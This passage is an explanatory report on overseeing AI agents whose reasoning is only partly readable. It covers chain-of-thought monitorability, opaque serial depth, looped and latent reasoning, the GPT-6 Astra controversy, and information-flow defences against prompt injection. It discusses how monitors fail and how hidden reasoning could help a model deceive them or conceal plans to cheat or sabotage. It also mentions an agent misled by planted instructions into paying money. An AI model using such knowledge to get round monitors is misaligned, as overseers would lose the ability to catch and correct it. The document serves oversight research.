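# Overseeing AI systems whose reasoning can be read only in part

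## What it means for an AI system's reasoning to be partly readable

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as searching files, running code, sending messages and moving money. Most capable agents write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and a person or another program can read that text. But the text leaves out some of what determines the action. The deciding step may happen in the network's internal calculations, the text may give a reason that played no part in the answer, or the agent may rely on a document whose author nobody can check. Anyone overseeing such an agent therefore has a record that is incomplete and sometimes misleading.

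### From tokens to actions

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. It produces each token in a forward pass, which converts the text so far into long lists of numbers (activations), sends them through a stack of layers that each transform them, and then selects the next token. The model appends that token to the text and runs another forward pass. Nearly all frontier models use a kind of network called the transformer. A reasoning model spends many forward passes on a chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers or acts. Kahn's *Fortune* article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...* (2026) describes this text as a scratch pad that goes back through all the layers to produce each further step.

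The model acts by writing a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that ordinary software recognises and executes, such as a database query or a payment request. The result comes back to the model as more text. For example, a company's accounts agent might receive an invoice by email. It looks up the supplier in the company's records, writes a few lines of reasoning, concludes without explanation that the invoice is genuine, and asks to pay it.

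A monitor is a person or model that inspects the agent's reasoning, its actions or both for misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from AI companies and research institutes, describes an automated monitor that reads the chain of thought along with other relevant information and flags whatever looks suspicious. The developer can then block the action, substitute a safer one or look more closely. Language models now commonly do this reading, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's internal agents in stages. Classifiers first read activations, then a model reviews the agent's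 work, another agent investigates, and finally humans respond.

### Legible, faithful, monitorable

Discussions of readable reasoning often conflate legibility, faithfulness and monitorability. Text is legible if a person or a monitoring model can read and follow it. It is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer or action. Monitorability is how well a monitor can infer a stated property of the system's behaviour from the evidence it has, so it is a property of the whole arrangement rather than of the text alone. Besides reasoning text, the definition in UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) counts actions, outputs and anything else available as evidence.

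Suppose the accounts agent writes, "The amount matches the purchase order, so the invoice is genuine." The sentence is legible, but it is not faithful if the agent would have approved the same invoice with no purchase order on file because the email resembled others it had approved. If the agent really does work through the match but writes in Chinese, the text may be faithful, but a clerk who reads only English can't use it. A monitor can also succeed when the reasoning is false, for example by detecting that the account number on the payment request differs from the one the company paid last time.

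In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) grade the legibility of text from 0 to 4. Confused or mistaken reasoning can still score 4. They separately grade coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same output. The Chinese text would score 0 for legibility but could score 4 for coverage. They don't grade faithfulness because, they say, nobody can yet interpret a network's internal computation well enough to compare the text against it.

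Experiments also show that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is legible. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had models analyse computer code for security flaws, then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade the analyses. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. On 59 held-out cases from one model, its exact accuracy against human labels was 0.42, while always giving the most common label would have scored 0.53. In one case the model claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program overflow its memory buffer. The argument was fluent but wrong, because the functions involved all stop at the same null character. The jury passed it unanimously, and human reviewers rejected it. This is a small test of one jury on a hard task, and two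 humans with the same inputs agreed only moderately. Still, the jury had all the information it needed, so missing information cannot explain the failure.

The same researchers also found the opposite case. They gave models factual questions with a hint attributed to an authority, and a monitor correctly separated the answers that had changed from those that had not. Seven analyses of the network failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, so the researchers could not verify whether the text was faithful. I am not much impressed by the monitor's success either, because a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well.

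Even when a chain of thought is legible, a reader often cannot tell which segments are load-bearing, meaning that removing or changing them would alter the answer or action. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each step by cutting the chain of thought there, letting the model finish it 50 times, and counting how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two nearly interchangeable remarks wondering whether it had made an error. One exposed a sign error the model had already made in the position of a point and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%, while the other left the chance unchanged. Models that tried to pick out the decisive steps by reading the text beat a simple baseline but fell well short of what the data allowed. A step that leaves the chance unchanged may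 still matter, because the new continuations contain their own reasoning and may reach the answer by another route.

### Kinds of opaque segment

An opaque segment is any part of the process leading to an action that an overseer cannot read, or can read but cannot rely on. Much of this opaque material is written in clear English.

The most common kind of unreadable segment is the computation inside a forward pass. Every token requires a forward pass, so an agent has as many of these segments as it has tokens, even if it writes out its reasoning at length. Each segment is short because the model must output a token once it reaches its last layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2026) calls this limit opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computing steps a system can take without passing through a readable intermediate step.

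Latent reasoning lengthens that chain. The model carries out multi-step reasoning in its internal numbers and feeds them back into itself where an ordinary model would write a token. A looped transformer runs a block of layers several times on its own output before producing any text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) describes the full-bandwidth transformer as more worrying, a design that can keep passing unreadable state forward through everything the model reads and writes. Kahn's article concerned reports that OpenAI had used looping in part of its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited their use of looping so that the reasoning stayed legible.

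Reasoning can also be readable without having produced the answer. Emmons and colleagues point out that if a task is easy enough to finish inside a forward pass or two, the chain of thought may be a rationalisation the model writes afterwards. Researchers can't tell this from the wording, so they have to intervene, for instance by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

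Garbled or compressed text is relatively easy to spot but hard to use. Training that rewards only correct results does little to keep a model's reasoning in normal English. Korbak reported in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that models already use some words in idiosyncratic ways, with unclear consequences for monitoring. But Emmons and colleagues found that five models from 2025 all scored above 97% for legibility on hard problems, although DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese. Many providers also compress the reasoning afterward by releasing a summary in place of the raw text. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may drop the hedging and backtracking that a monitor needs, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

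The last kind comes from outside the model, in tool outputs, stored memories and messages from other agents. An overseer can read this text but can't tell from it where it originated. A supplier record that a fraudster altered looks exactly like one that the finance department entered. Sometimes the chain of thought exposes the problem, as in a line that Korbak and colleagues quote from the research literature: "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". But an agent that accepts the false record as true will not write anything like this. At present, agents mostly keep memories and exchange messages as text. Taylor (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, an AISI report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, warns that future systems may store memories as lists of numbers, in which case an overseer could not read the content either.

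### The invoice, step by step

The accounts agent runs into several of these kinds in a single payment.

| Step | What an overseer can read | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent reads the emailed invoice | The email and the invoice | Who really sent them |
| 2. It calls the supplier lookup | The query | Only the forward passes behind the query |
| 3. The database returns a supplier record | Name, address, bank account | Who entered or last changed the record |
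| 4. The agent reasons in text | A few lines on the amount, the order number and the supplier | Whether those lines affected the verdict |
| 5. It concludes that the invoice is genuine | One sentence | Whatever led to that sentence |
| 6. It asks to pay | Payee, amount, account number | Only the forward passes behind the request |

The unexplained verdict in step 5 is the obvious weak point, but explaining it would not make the payment safe. If the record in step 3 is false, the agent can reason from it faithfully, explain every inference, and still send the money to a thief. Taylor treats monitoring actions alone as a minimum safeguard, useful where a harmful action is plainly incriminating, but a fraudulent payment to a plausible supplier looks like any other payment.

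### Why reasoning text is informative at all

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why chains of thought are still worth reading: models need to write out their reasoning to do some tasks, and on others they tend to write it out even when they don't need to.

The argument from necessity rests on how a transformer moves information. Within a forward pass, results travel only from lower layers to higher ones. Later positions in the text can draw on activations from earlier positions, but this never carries a result from a higher layer to a lower one. A result can return to the lower layers only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back in. A network with 100 layers can therefore apply at most 100 layers' worth of consecutive steps before the work has to pass through text, however long the prompt. If a task needs more consecutive steps, the model must use its chain of thought as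 working memory. Korbak and colleagues add the empirical premise that humans can by default understand what the model writes there, because models learn from human text and mostly keep using words as people do.

The argument from propensity rests only on observation. Models' written reasoning often includes their intentions, even intentions to cheat on a task or sabotage it, when the task doesn't require writing them down. Models are also fairly bad at keeping intentions out of it, a limitation that OpenAI welcomed in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

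Necessity supports stronger claims than propensity because it concerns what a model cannot do. If a harmful plan is too long for a model to work out without writing, then a model that carries it out must have put some of the reasoning in the text, where a monitor could find it. A clean transcript is therefore evidence that there was no such plan. If the model only has a propensity to reason in text, a clean transcript is much weaker evidence, since the model may have done the harmful reasoning in its activations. Korbak and colleagues accept that monitoring based on propensity catches some misbehaviour without giving strong evidence of safety. A propensity is also easier to lose, since a penalty on long reasoning, or the model detecting that its text is being read, could weaken it with no change to the architecture.

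Even the stronger argument has gaps, which its proponents list. It shows only that some of the reasoning must appear in the text, and that part may be harmless. The model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings. It is also unclear whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning at all. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that monitoring the chain of thought will miss harms that need no complex reasoning.

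That concession matters for the accounts agent because judging whether an invoice looks genuine is probably easy for a current model and may take only a forward pass or two. In the talk, Korbak complained that researchers overstate unfaithfulness because they study tasks on which models do not need to write anything down. The complaint is fair if the worry is an elaborate sabotage plot, but it is less reassuring for a company whose agent makes thousands of easy decisions involving money. For those decisions, the overseer can rely only on the propensity argument.

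Both arguments are also weakening. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tracks two proxies for monitorability that correspond closely to the two arguments. The first is how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, which improves as base models get better at predicting text and with some changes of architecture. The second is how far a model can control what its chain of thought contains, which reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase. The researchers call both measures imperfect and expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

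### Finding, bounding, deciding

An overseer of the accounts agent therefore has three questions to answer. The first is which segments between the email and the payment request are opaque, and which of those the request depends on. The second is how much those segments can influence, such as whether a false record or an unexplained verdict could send money to a new account or only delay a payment to a known one. The third is whether this payment should go ahead on the agent's statement alone, or only with a written case that a reviewer can check without trusting anything unreadable.

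No single kind of evidence answers all three questions. Formal analysis helps mostly with bounding, since it can set an upper limit on how much reasoning fits between readable steps, or on the effect of an unread segment, but it doesn't show how a particular model uses that capacity. Controlled experiments, in which researchers change or remove reasoning text, help identify the parts that the result depends on, at least for the tasks and models tested. Measurements inside the network can find information missing from the text, though the network may never use it. Developers' tests show how well monitors work on frontier models. OpenAI has built 13 evaluations across 24 environments for such tests, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a decline from earlier models. Incidents reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Expert surveys offer judgement where data are missing,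 but experts can disagree, as the specialists interviewed for UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* did on whether latent reasoning will displace readable text. Approval systems and laws that demand reasons are relevant to the decision itself, because they show what justification an institution can require before an action and whether anyone checks it.

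## How much reasoning an architecture allows between readable steps

The argument that a model must write out long reasoning depends on how much it can compute between one token and the next. Counting layers gives only a rough answer because a layer is an informal unit. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, three Google DeepMind researchers ask whether a step that only rescales numbers should count as a layer, and whether an attention layer, in which the model draws on earlier tokens, should count for more than a simple one. They avoid the problem by using circuit depth, a measure from computational complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem requires.

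### Circuit depth

A circuit breaks a computation into small operations called gates, connected by wires that each carry one number. A gate can run as soon as its inputs arrive, so gates that don't depend on each other can run at the same time. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but a depth of only three, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair. In general, adding *n* numbers takes a depth of ⌈log₂ *n*⌉, the base-2 logarithm rounded up.

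Depth counts the steps that must happen in sequence, regardless of how much work happens in parallel. This makes it a suitable measure for transformers, which perform many operations in parallel but only a limited number of sequential steps per token.

The count is meaningful only if there are limits on what a gate can do, because otherwise one gate could replace the whole network. The DeepMind researchers allow two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers by an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger, so the result for a longer series doesn't depend on how the numbers are grouped. The other applies a function to a single number, provided each piece of the function is smooth enough to approximate with a few terms of a power series. The researchers also assume that every number has the same fixed precision, so a network that used far more digits than usual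 would need separate treatment.

The depth of a network is then the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

depth(*f*) = the minimum, over permitted circuits *C* that compute *f*, of the longest path in *C*

A circuit is permitted only if its size is at most polynomial in the network's number of parameters, which roughly means that it can't be astronomically larger than the network. Without this limit, a lookup table that lists the network's output for every possible input would qualify. Such a table is exponentially large but shallow, so it would make even very long reasoning look short.

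The DeepMind researchers extend the analysis from a single network to an agent that writes thousands of tokens by joining the successive forward passes into one large circuit, with the output of each pass wired to the input of the next. They then mark some nodes, or points in the circuit, as readable. These always include the inputs and final outputs, and for an ordinary model they also include every token of the chain of thought. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between readable nodes.

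Finding the shallowest circuit that computes the function is generally intractable, but any circuit that computes it, including the network's own implementation, gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. To calculate the bound from an implementation, one traces every path from each readable node back towards the inputs, stopping at any other readable node, and adds up the depth of the operations along each path. The bound is the largest total.

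The researchers work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1) and applies the ReLU (1), for a depth of 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four inputs by weights (1), adds the four results (2) and applies the ReLU (1), for a depth of 4.
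- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them (2), for a depth of 3.

The bound is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The network performs 24 multiplications, but any one path contains only three of them.

The same accounting, done by hand for Google's open Gemma 3 models at their maximum text lengths, gives bounds of 4,490 for the 1B model (one billion parameters), 6,206 for the 4B, 8,754 for the 12B and 11,662 for the 27B. For the largest model the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds only 20. The researchers also released a program that computes bounds in seconds, where a careful hand calculation can take hours. Its figures for Gemma 3 are about 28% too high because it misses some ways of merging operations.

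The researchers also ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the network's parameters. The model had 11 billion active parameters, and the program computed a bound of 4,096 for it, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than conventional ones. The comparison is loose, though, because the test model had only 28 layers, and the number of layers largely determines the bound.

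Under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input size can't solve some problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time. One of these problems is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing actions step by step under uncertainty. A network of limited depth should therefore struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass. But this result describes how difficulty grows as problems get larger, and it doesn't establish the depth at which a particular model becomes able to plan something dangerous.

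### How depth grows in different architectures

The Gemma figures cover one family of models. To compare designs, the DeepMind researchers use O-notation, which describes how a quantity grows and ignores constant factors. *L* is the number of layers, *D* is the width (how many numbers represent each token) and *T* is the number of tokens. The last column of the table assumes 60 layers, a width of 8,192, 131,072 tokens and, for latent reasoning, 1,000 steps. Because these figures leave out the constants, they are useful only for comparison with each other.

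| Architecture | What an unreadable path can do | Growth of depth | Illustrative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Climb the layers once, then end in a token | O(*L*(log *T* + log *D*)) | 1,800 |
| Recurrent network | Climb the layers and also step from token to token | O((*L* + *T*) log *D*) | 1.7 million |
| Continuous latent chain of thought | Climb the layers, return to the bottom and climb again | O(*L* × latent steps × (log *T* + log *D*)) | 1.8 million |
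| Persistent unreadable memory | Continue from one task to the next | No bound in *L*, *T* and *D* | None |

In a transformer, each layer adds up numbers across the width and across the earlier text, which is why there are two logarithms. A recurrent network carries an internal state from each token to the next. An unreadable path can follow that state through the whole text, so depth grows in proportion to the text's length. In a continuous latent chain of thought, each latent step adds the depth of a full forward pass.

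Persistent memory can increase the depth of unreadable reasoning the most. Suppose the accounts agent stored its impression of each supplier as a list of activations, read it back whenever an invoice arrived, and updated it afterwards. Its verdict on today's invoice could then depend on months of computation that never passed through text. An overseer could still calculate an upper limit on the depth by counting every update, but the researchers expect it to be too high to give any assurance. If the agent stored its notes as readable text instead, the depth would be no greater than without a memory.

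All these results depend on what counts as readable. For the table's third row, the researchers assume that latent steps are unreadable, though they allow that some technique might translate them into words. A similar question arises for text diffusion models, which draft many tokens at once and revise the whole draft repeatedly. If every intermediate draft counts as readable, the model's depth is that of a single revision, even though a series of half-finished drafts may explain much less than a chain of thought does.

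### Counting only text rooted in human language

The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research proposed a fixed rule for readability on its blog in September 2026, and Sheffield and colleagues then developed it into a paper. Under their rule, a node counts as readable only if it is "natural-language-rooted", and they call the resulting measure NLS depth.

A node has to meet three criteria. First, the model must have learned to produce the node's outputs by imitating material that humans understand, such as prose, code or images. Second, nobody may have added other outputs, apart from a few markers with a plain meaning, such as one for the end of a text. Third, the developer must not have altered the model so that it treats its tokens as some other kind of data.

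One consequence, which Sheffield and colleagues spell out, is that a node does not count as readable if the training signal can pass through it. Developers train networks by backpropagation, which sends a signal backwards from an error to find how each internal number should change. When a model picks a token, it makes a discrete choice that stops this signal. If the signal could pass through the token, training would adjust the token to be as useful as possible to the next layer, with nothing to keep it meaningful to people.

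The third criterion closes a loophole. A developer could take a model that reasons in activations and insert a second network between the steps, trained to turn the activations into paragraphs and back. Every intermediate state would then be text. But training would have shaped the paragraphs to reconstruct the activations, so their meaning might be very different from what it appears to be.

Redwood's rules for gates are also more permissive. A gate may compute any function that turns two 32-bit numbers into one, and a circuit may contain up to 10²⁶ gates. Several operations can often merge into one such gate, which lowers the depth count. For Gemma 3 1B, Redwood counts 73 for each of the 22 layers that look back over only 512 tokens, 79 for each of the four layers that look back over the whole text, and 32 for choosing the output token. The total is 1,954, less than half the DeepMind figure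 of 4,490 for the same model. Depth figures are comparable only if they were calculated under the same rules.

For a standard transformer, the depth is approximately

layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17)

Most of the serial depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers. In each layer, four of these sums run across the model's width or something close to it, and one runs across the text. The constant 17 in the formula covers everything else. For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 1,976, which is very close to the detailed count.

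For a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the base-2 logarithms of the width and text length are 13 and 17. Each layer therefore has a depth of 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, and the whole model has a depth of 60 × 86 = 5,160. If the model runs all its layers four times before each token, the depth is 20,640. If it runs 30 of its layers four times and the other 30 once, it has the equivalent of 150 layers and a depth of 12,900. If it takes 1,000 latent steps without writing a readable token, the depth is 5.16 million.

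Ordinary scaling adds much less depth than looping. Doubling the width of the 60-layer model raises its depth only from 5,160 to 5,400. Redwood Research found that depth in open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers divide it between model size and data as the standard scaling laws recommend, depth should grow about 22% a year and double every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text had a depth above 17,000. Looping the 60-layer model four times would give it more depth than any of them, an increase equal to about seven years of growth at the projected rate.

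### Where the rule draws the line

A looped transformer multiplies its depth by the number of loops, so Sheffield and colleagues class the increase as anything from moderate to very large. A 60-layer network that runs twice is about as deep as a 120-layer network that runs once. They see no sharp break between looped and ordinary designs at that scale, but a developer can keep adding loops.

COCONUT, a method from Meta, replaces written reasoning steps by feeding the model's final activations back into its first layer. Training backpropagates through these activations, which can take a continuous range of values, whereas tokens come from a fixed vocabulary. The activations fail Redwood's test on both grounds. A sequence of 1,000 COCONUT steps has 1,000 times the depth of one forward pass.

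Abstract tokens look more like text. The developer trains the model to reason with a set of new symbols that have no connection to any human language. The model still picks one symbol at a time, but it did not learn the symbols from human material, so they do not count as readable and every step adds to the depth. The same is true of methods that feed the model a weighted blend of several possible next words.

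The full-bandwidth transformer keeps its ordinary tokens and adds a second, continuous channel. The words may meet all of Redwood's criteria, but a path of computation can run through the continuous channel for the whole text. A reader would see a normal chain of thought and might have no sign that much of the reasoning had happened in the continuous channel.

Text diffusion models can have low or high depth. Depth stays low if each revision passes only tokens to the next. Google's DiffusionGemma also passes on unreadable numbers, so its depth is high. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that even token-only models would be harder to follow than a chain of thought, because they change text all over the draft at once, and say a stricter definition could reasonably exclude them.

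They are less certain about test-time training, in which a model adjusts its weights while it works on a task. They count it as a large increase in how much reasoning can happen between readable steps, because the updates could carry results from the last layer back to the first. They would accept treating the simplest version less strictly, where the model only gets better at predicting the text it is reading. They worry more about some newer methods, because an outer round of training teaches the model to make updates that will help it later in the same task.

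Mamba models look recurrent because they carry an unreadable state from token to token when they run, but they are only moderately deeper than similar transformers. A mathematically equivalent calculation gets the same result in parallel with only a logarithmic increase in depth, and circuit depth depends on the function being computed, not on how it is run. The Chinese model Kimi K3 uses a related technique and is also deeper than its layer count suggests, which Sheffield and colleagues consider somewhat concerning.

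### What a depth figure can't settle

Redwood designed its measure so that a developer could calculate it before training a model, from the architecture, the training recipe and the way the model will run. This helps a company decide what to build, but the measure does not reflect later changes in the model's language. If reinforcement learning turned the 60-layer model's chain of thought into private shorthand, the model's depth would still be 5,160. The depth would also stay the same if a developer trained the model to do several written steps in one forward pass, even though the model would then be doing more of the hidden reasoning that its architecture allows.

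Redwood Research considered requiring the text to stay legible but tentatively decided against it. A developer that wanted a low figure for the depth of reasoning between readable steps would have a reason to train the chain of thought to look like clean English, which could make the text less faithful while it appeared to improve. The developer also could not know that depth in advance.

The calculated depth depends far more on which nodes count as readable than on any detail of the arithmetic. Redwood also discusses a simpler rule, under which any point where the model outputs only a small amount of information counts as readable, including abstract tokens. If the 60-layer model wrote 1,000 abstract tokens, its depth would be 5,160 under the simpler rule and 5.16 million under the main one.

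The DeepMind researchers let whoever does the calculation decide which nodes count as readable, and suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the node alone, ideally after searching for questions the reader will get wrong. The other is to ask what training optimised the node to do. Training a model to imitate human writing favours readability, while training it to solve hard problems optimises for something other than readability. They think imitation still has the stronger influence on current chains of thought, but that this may change if developers greatly expand reasoning training.

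Even a node that everyone agrees is readable may explain little. When the accounts agent writes "genuine", the word ends the opaque path and the count restarts at zero, but the overseer knows only the verdict, not how the agent reached it. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that a node is a snapshot of a computation and that their measure doesn't capture whether a series of snapshots adds up to an explanation.

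A bound on depth also limits how long hidden reasoning can be, but not what it is about. A model may need very few consecutive steps to judge an invoice, recognise a test or prefer one supplier to another. Depth also does not measure how much a model does in parallel. A thousand agents that exchanged activations could do far more hidden work than one agent with an equally long unreadable path. Redwood Research therefore suggests also tracking the total computation that a group of models can do without passing through readable text.

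The measure can also overstate how much hidden reasoning is possible. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth because each of its 61 layers twice runs a repetitive rescaling procedure that takes about 100 steps, for a total of about 12,200. Each run takes in only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it can't contain any dangerous reasoning. Redwood calls this a flaw in its definition. A high depth is therefore a reason to check where the depth comes from, though a low one rules out long hidden chains of reasoning if the marked nodes are in fact readable.

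Researchers disagree about how many consecutive operations a system should be allowed between readable steps. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a blog post from September 2026, describes two positions. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger had proposed treating a system as reasoning mainly in text if it can perform at most 100,000 consecutive operations without passing through text. Roger estimated that a forward pass of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, takes about 400 operations, so GPT-3 could loop 250 times between readable steps and still qualify. Another researcher, Geoffrey Irving, called a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound", having come to think, after consulting experts in circuit complexity, that a limit achieves little unless it is very low.

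The two may be using different units. The post's author takes Irving to mean layers. For GPT-3, which has 96 layers, Redwood's formula gives a depth of about 8,000, while Roger counted 400. Irving's objection is still the more persuasive one for oversight. Some problems provably need depth, but nobody has shown that deceiving a monitor is one of them, or how much depth it would take. Experiments that measure what models can do without written reasoning address that question more directly than counting circuit depth does.

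### When loops share their stored results

The depth of a looped transformer depends on the number of loops per token only if the model stores each loop's results separately.

As a transformer processes text, it saves intermediate results for each token at each layer in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for later tokens. In an ordinary transformer, each layer reads only what the same layer saved for earlier tokens, so the cache never carries a result from a higher layer to a lower one.

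A looped model can preserve this order by giving each loop its own section of the cache. That takes memory, so one published design for looped models lets loops share sections. Suppose a model runs four loops but has room to store the results of only two. The third loop overwrites the first loop's results, and the fourth overwrites the second's. When the model starts on the next token, its first loop looks up the previous token's first-loop results but gets the third loop's instead. A result from late in the processing of one token has then reached an early stage of the next without passing through the text.

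The model can repeat this at every token. In the example, each new token lets the hidden path grow by two more loops. For the 60-layer model, that adds about 10,320 to the depth per token, or about 10 million over 1,000 tokens, which is more than in the earlier calculation with 1,000 latent steps. The model still has to write tokens to get more loops, but the words could be filler while the real reasoning runs through the cache.

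Sheffield and colleagues agree that sharing the cache across depths would increase NLS depth very substantially, in proportion to the number of tokens. The architecture would permit this extra depth, but a model would still have to learn to use it. A commentator quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* argued that models with a fixed number of loops can give each loop its own cache, and that sharing arises mostly with a variable number of loops, which works unreliably. If so, the designs that developers are most likely to deploy may not have the problem. But an outsider can't tell from the number of loops whether a model shares its cache, and would need to know how the cache works.

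### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

These distinctions became a public controversy on 1 September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved Astra's performance would also make it reveal less of its thinking. The technique was recurrent depth, another name for looping. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and one of Sheffield's co-authors, said the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. "Neuralese" is an informal name for latent reasoning.

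OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered within hours that the "depth of the computation graph" of Astra and the company's other frontier models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that monitoring chains of thought was becoming harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

Some of the alarm came from a misunderstanding of looping. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, with the loops happening before each token, although Kahn wrote that the final answer is its only natural-language output. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, and does not by itself suppress visible reasoning. A model that does more in each pass may need fewer written steps, but Raschka notes that making a model larger has the same effect. If Pachocki's figure is right and covers everything the model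 does between readable tokens, Astra is far below the millions of steps that latent reasoning would allow.

The statement gives depth only relative to GPT-4's, which OpenAI has not published. Pachocki also did not say how OpenAI counts depth, and the two published methods give results that differ by more than a factor of two for the same Gemma model. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth, calculating both the same way.

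OpenAI's best models before Astra may also be a better comparison than GPT-4 for judging what changed. The Redwood researchers think those models may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times deeper than they were. They say public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed to Astra's lower monitorability, though the cause is unclear.

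The phrase "computation graph" is also ambiguous. It could refer to the processing of one token or of a whole response, and Pachocki did not say whether Astra's loops share a cache. If they do and the figure is for one token, the statement would be true even if the hidden path grew with every token.

Greenblatt's main concern after the reply was that the number of loops might be a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. Greenblatt asked whether the company could run Astra at much greater depth with little or no further training, whether Astra's ability to reason without writing had jumped, and whether the new architecture made it natural to add far more depth in a later model. Conventional transformers have no such dial, because adding depth requires a developer to train a new network from the start.

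Attempts to increase the number of loops have had mixed results. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that one research model with 3.5 billion parameters could use 64 loops. In other experiments, looped models became unpredictable when run for more loops than they had trained with, and the largest published looped model, at 20 billion parameters, used only two. The author had an AI model compile most of this survey and had not read most of the papers, so it is a rough guide at best. The author guesses that Astra runs three or four loops. In the author's view, twice GPT-4's depth is too little for a model to devise a robust way to deceive its monitors, but ten or twenty times might be enough.

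Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than that competitors might copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with technical specifications. Pachocki has promised more detail about the architecture. When Sheffield and colleagues published their paper, they could still say only that "some reporting suggests" Astra is a looped transformer.

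## Formal limits on what an unreadable segment can influence

Even a system with little opaque serial depth can decide whether to pay an invoice in reasoning that an overseer can't read, so the overseer also needs to limit what the result of that reasoning can affect. Information-flow control, a fifty-year-old method from computer security, does this by attaching labels to data, carrying the labels through each computation, and blocking certain uses of the labelled data.

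### Labels and non-interference

Dorothy Denning set out the basic scheme in 1976. Every piece of data has a label. The labels form a lattice, an order in which any two labels have a join, which is the least restrictive label at least as restrictive as both. When a computation combines two inputs, its output gets the join of their labels. A policy lists which labels may reach which destinations.

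The simplest lattice for secrecy has two labels, public and secret, and anything computed from secret data is secret. For integrity, which concerns whether data deserves trust, the labels are trusted and untrusted, and anything computed from untrusted data is untrusted. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that labels can also list people. If A, B and C could have written one document and B, C and D another, then any of the four could have influenced a summary of both. A label that records where data came from is called a provenance label.

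In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined non-interference, the property that such a system should ideally guarantee. They were concerned with secrets, but the accounts agent needs the integrity version. Let *x* and *y* be two possible inputs to a program *P*, and let =ₜ mean "identical in every trusted part". Then:

*x* =ₜ *y* ⟹ *P*(*x*) =ₜ *P*(*y*)

In words, if two inputs differ only in their untrusted parts, the trusted parts of the output are the same. If every payment has to be trusted, no email from a stranger can cause or alter a payment.

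This property is demanding because it covers influence through decisions as well as copying. A program that sends the word "rich" whenever an account balance passes a threshold does not copy the balance, but anyone who sees the message learns something about it. Security researchers call copying an explicit flow and influence through decisions an implicit flow.

### How FIDES and CaMeL apply labels to agents

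Developers have applied these ideas to language-model agents mainly to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent was only supposed to read. Filters look for suspicious wording, which an attacker can change. Label-based systems track where the text came from, regardless of its wording.

FIDES, built by Costa's team at Microsoft, works as follows.

1. The user's request and the developer's instructions start out trusted and public. Tools attach labels to the data they return.
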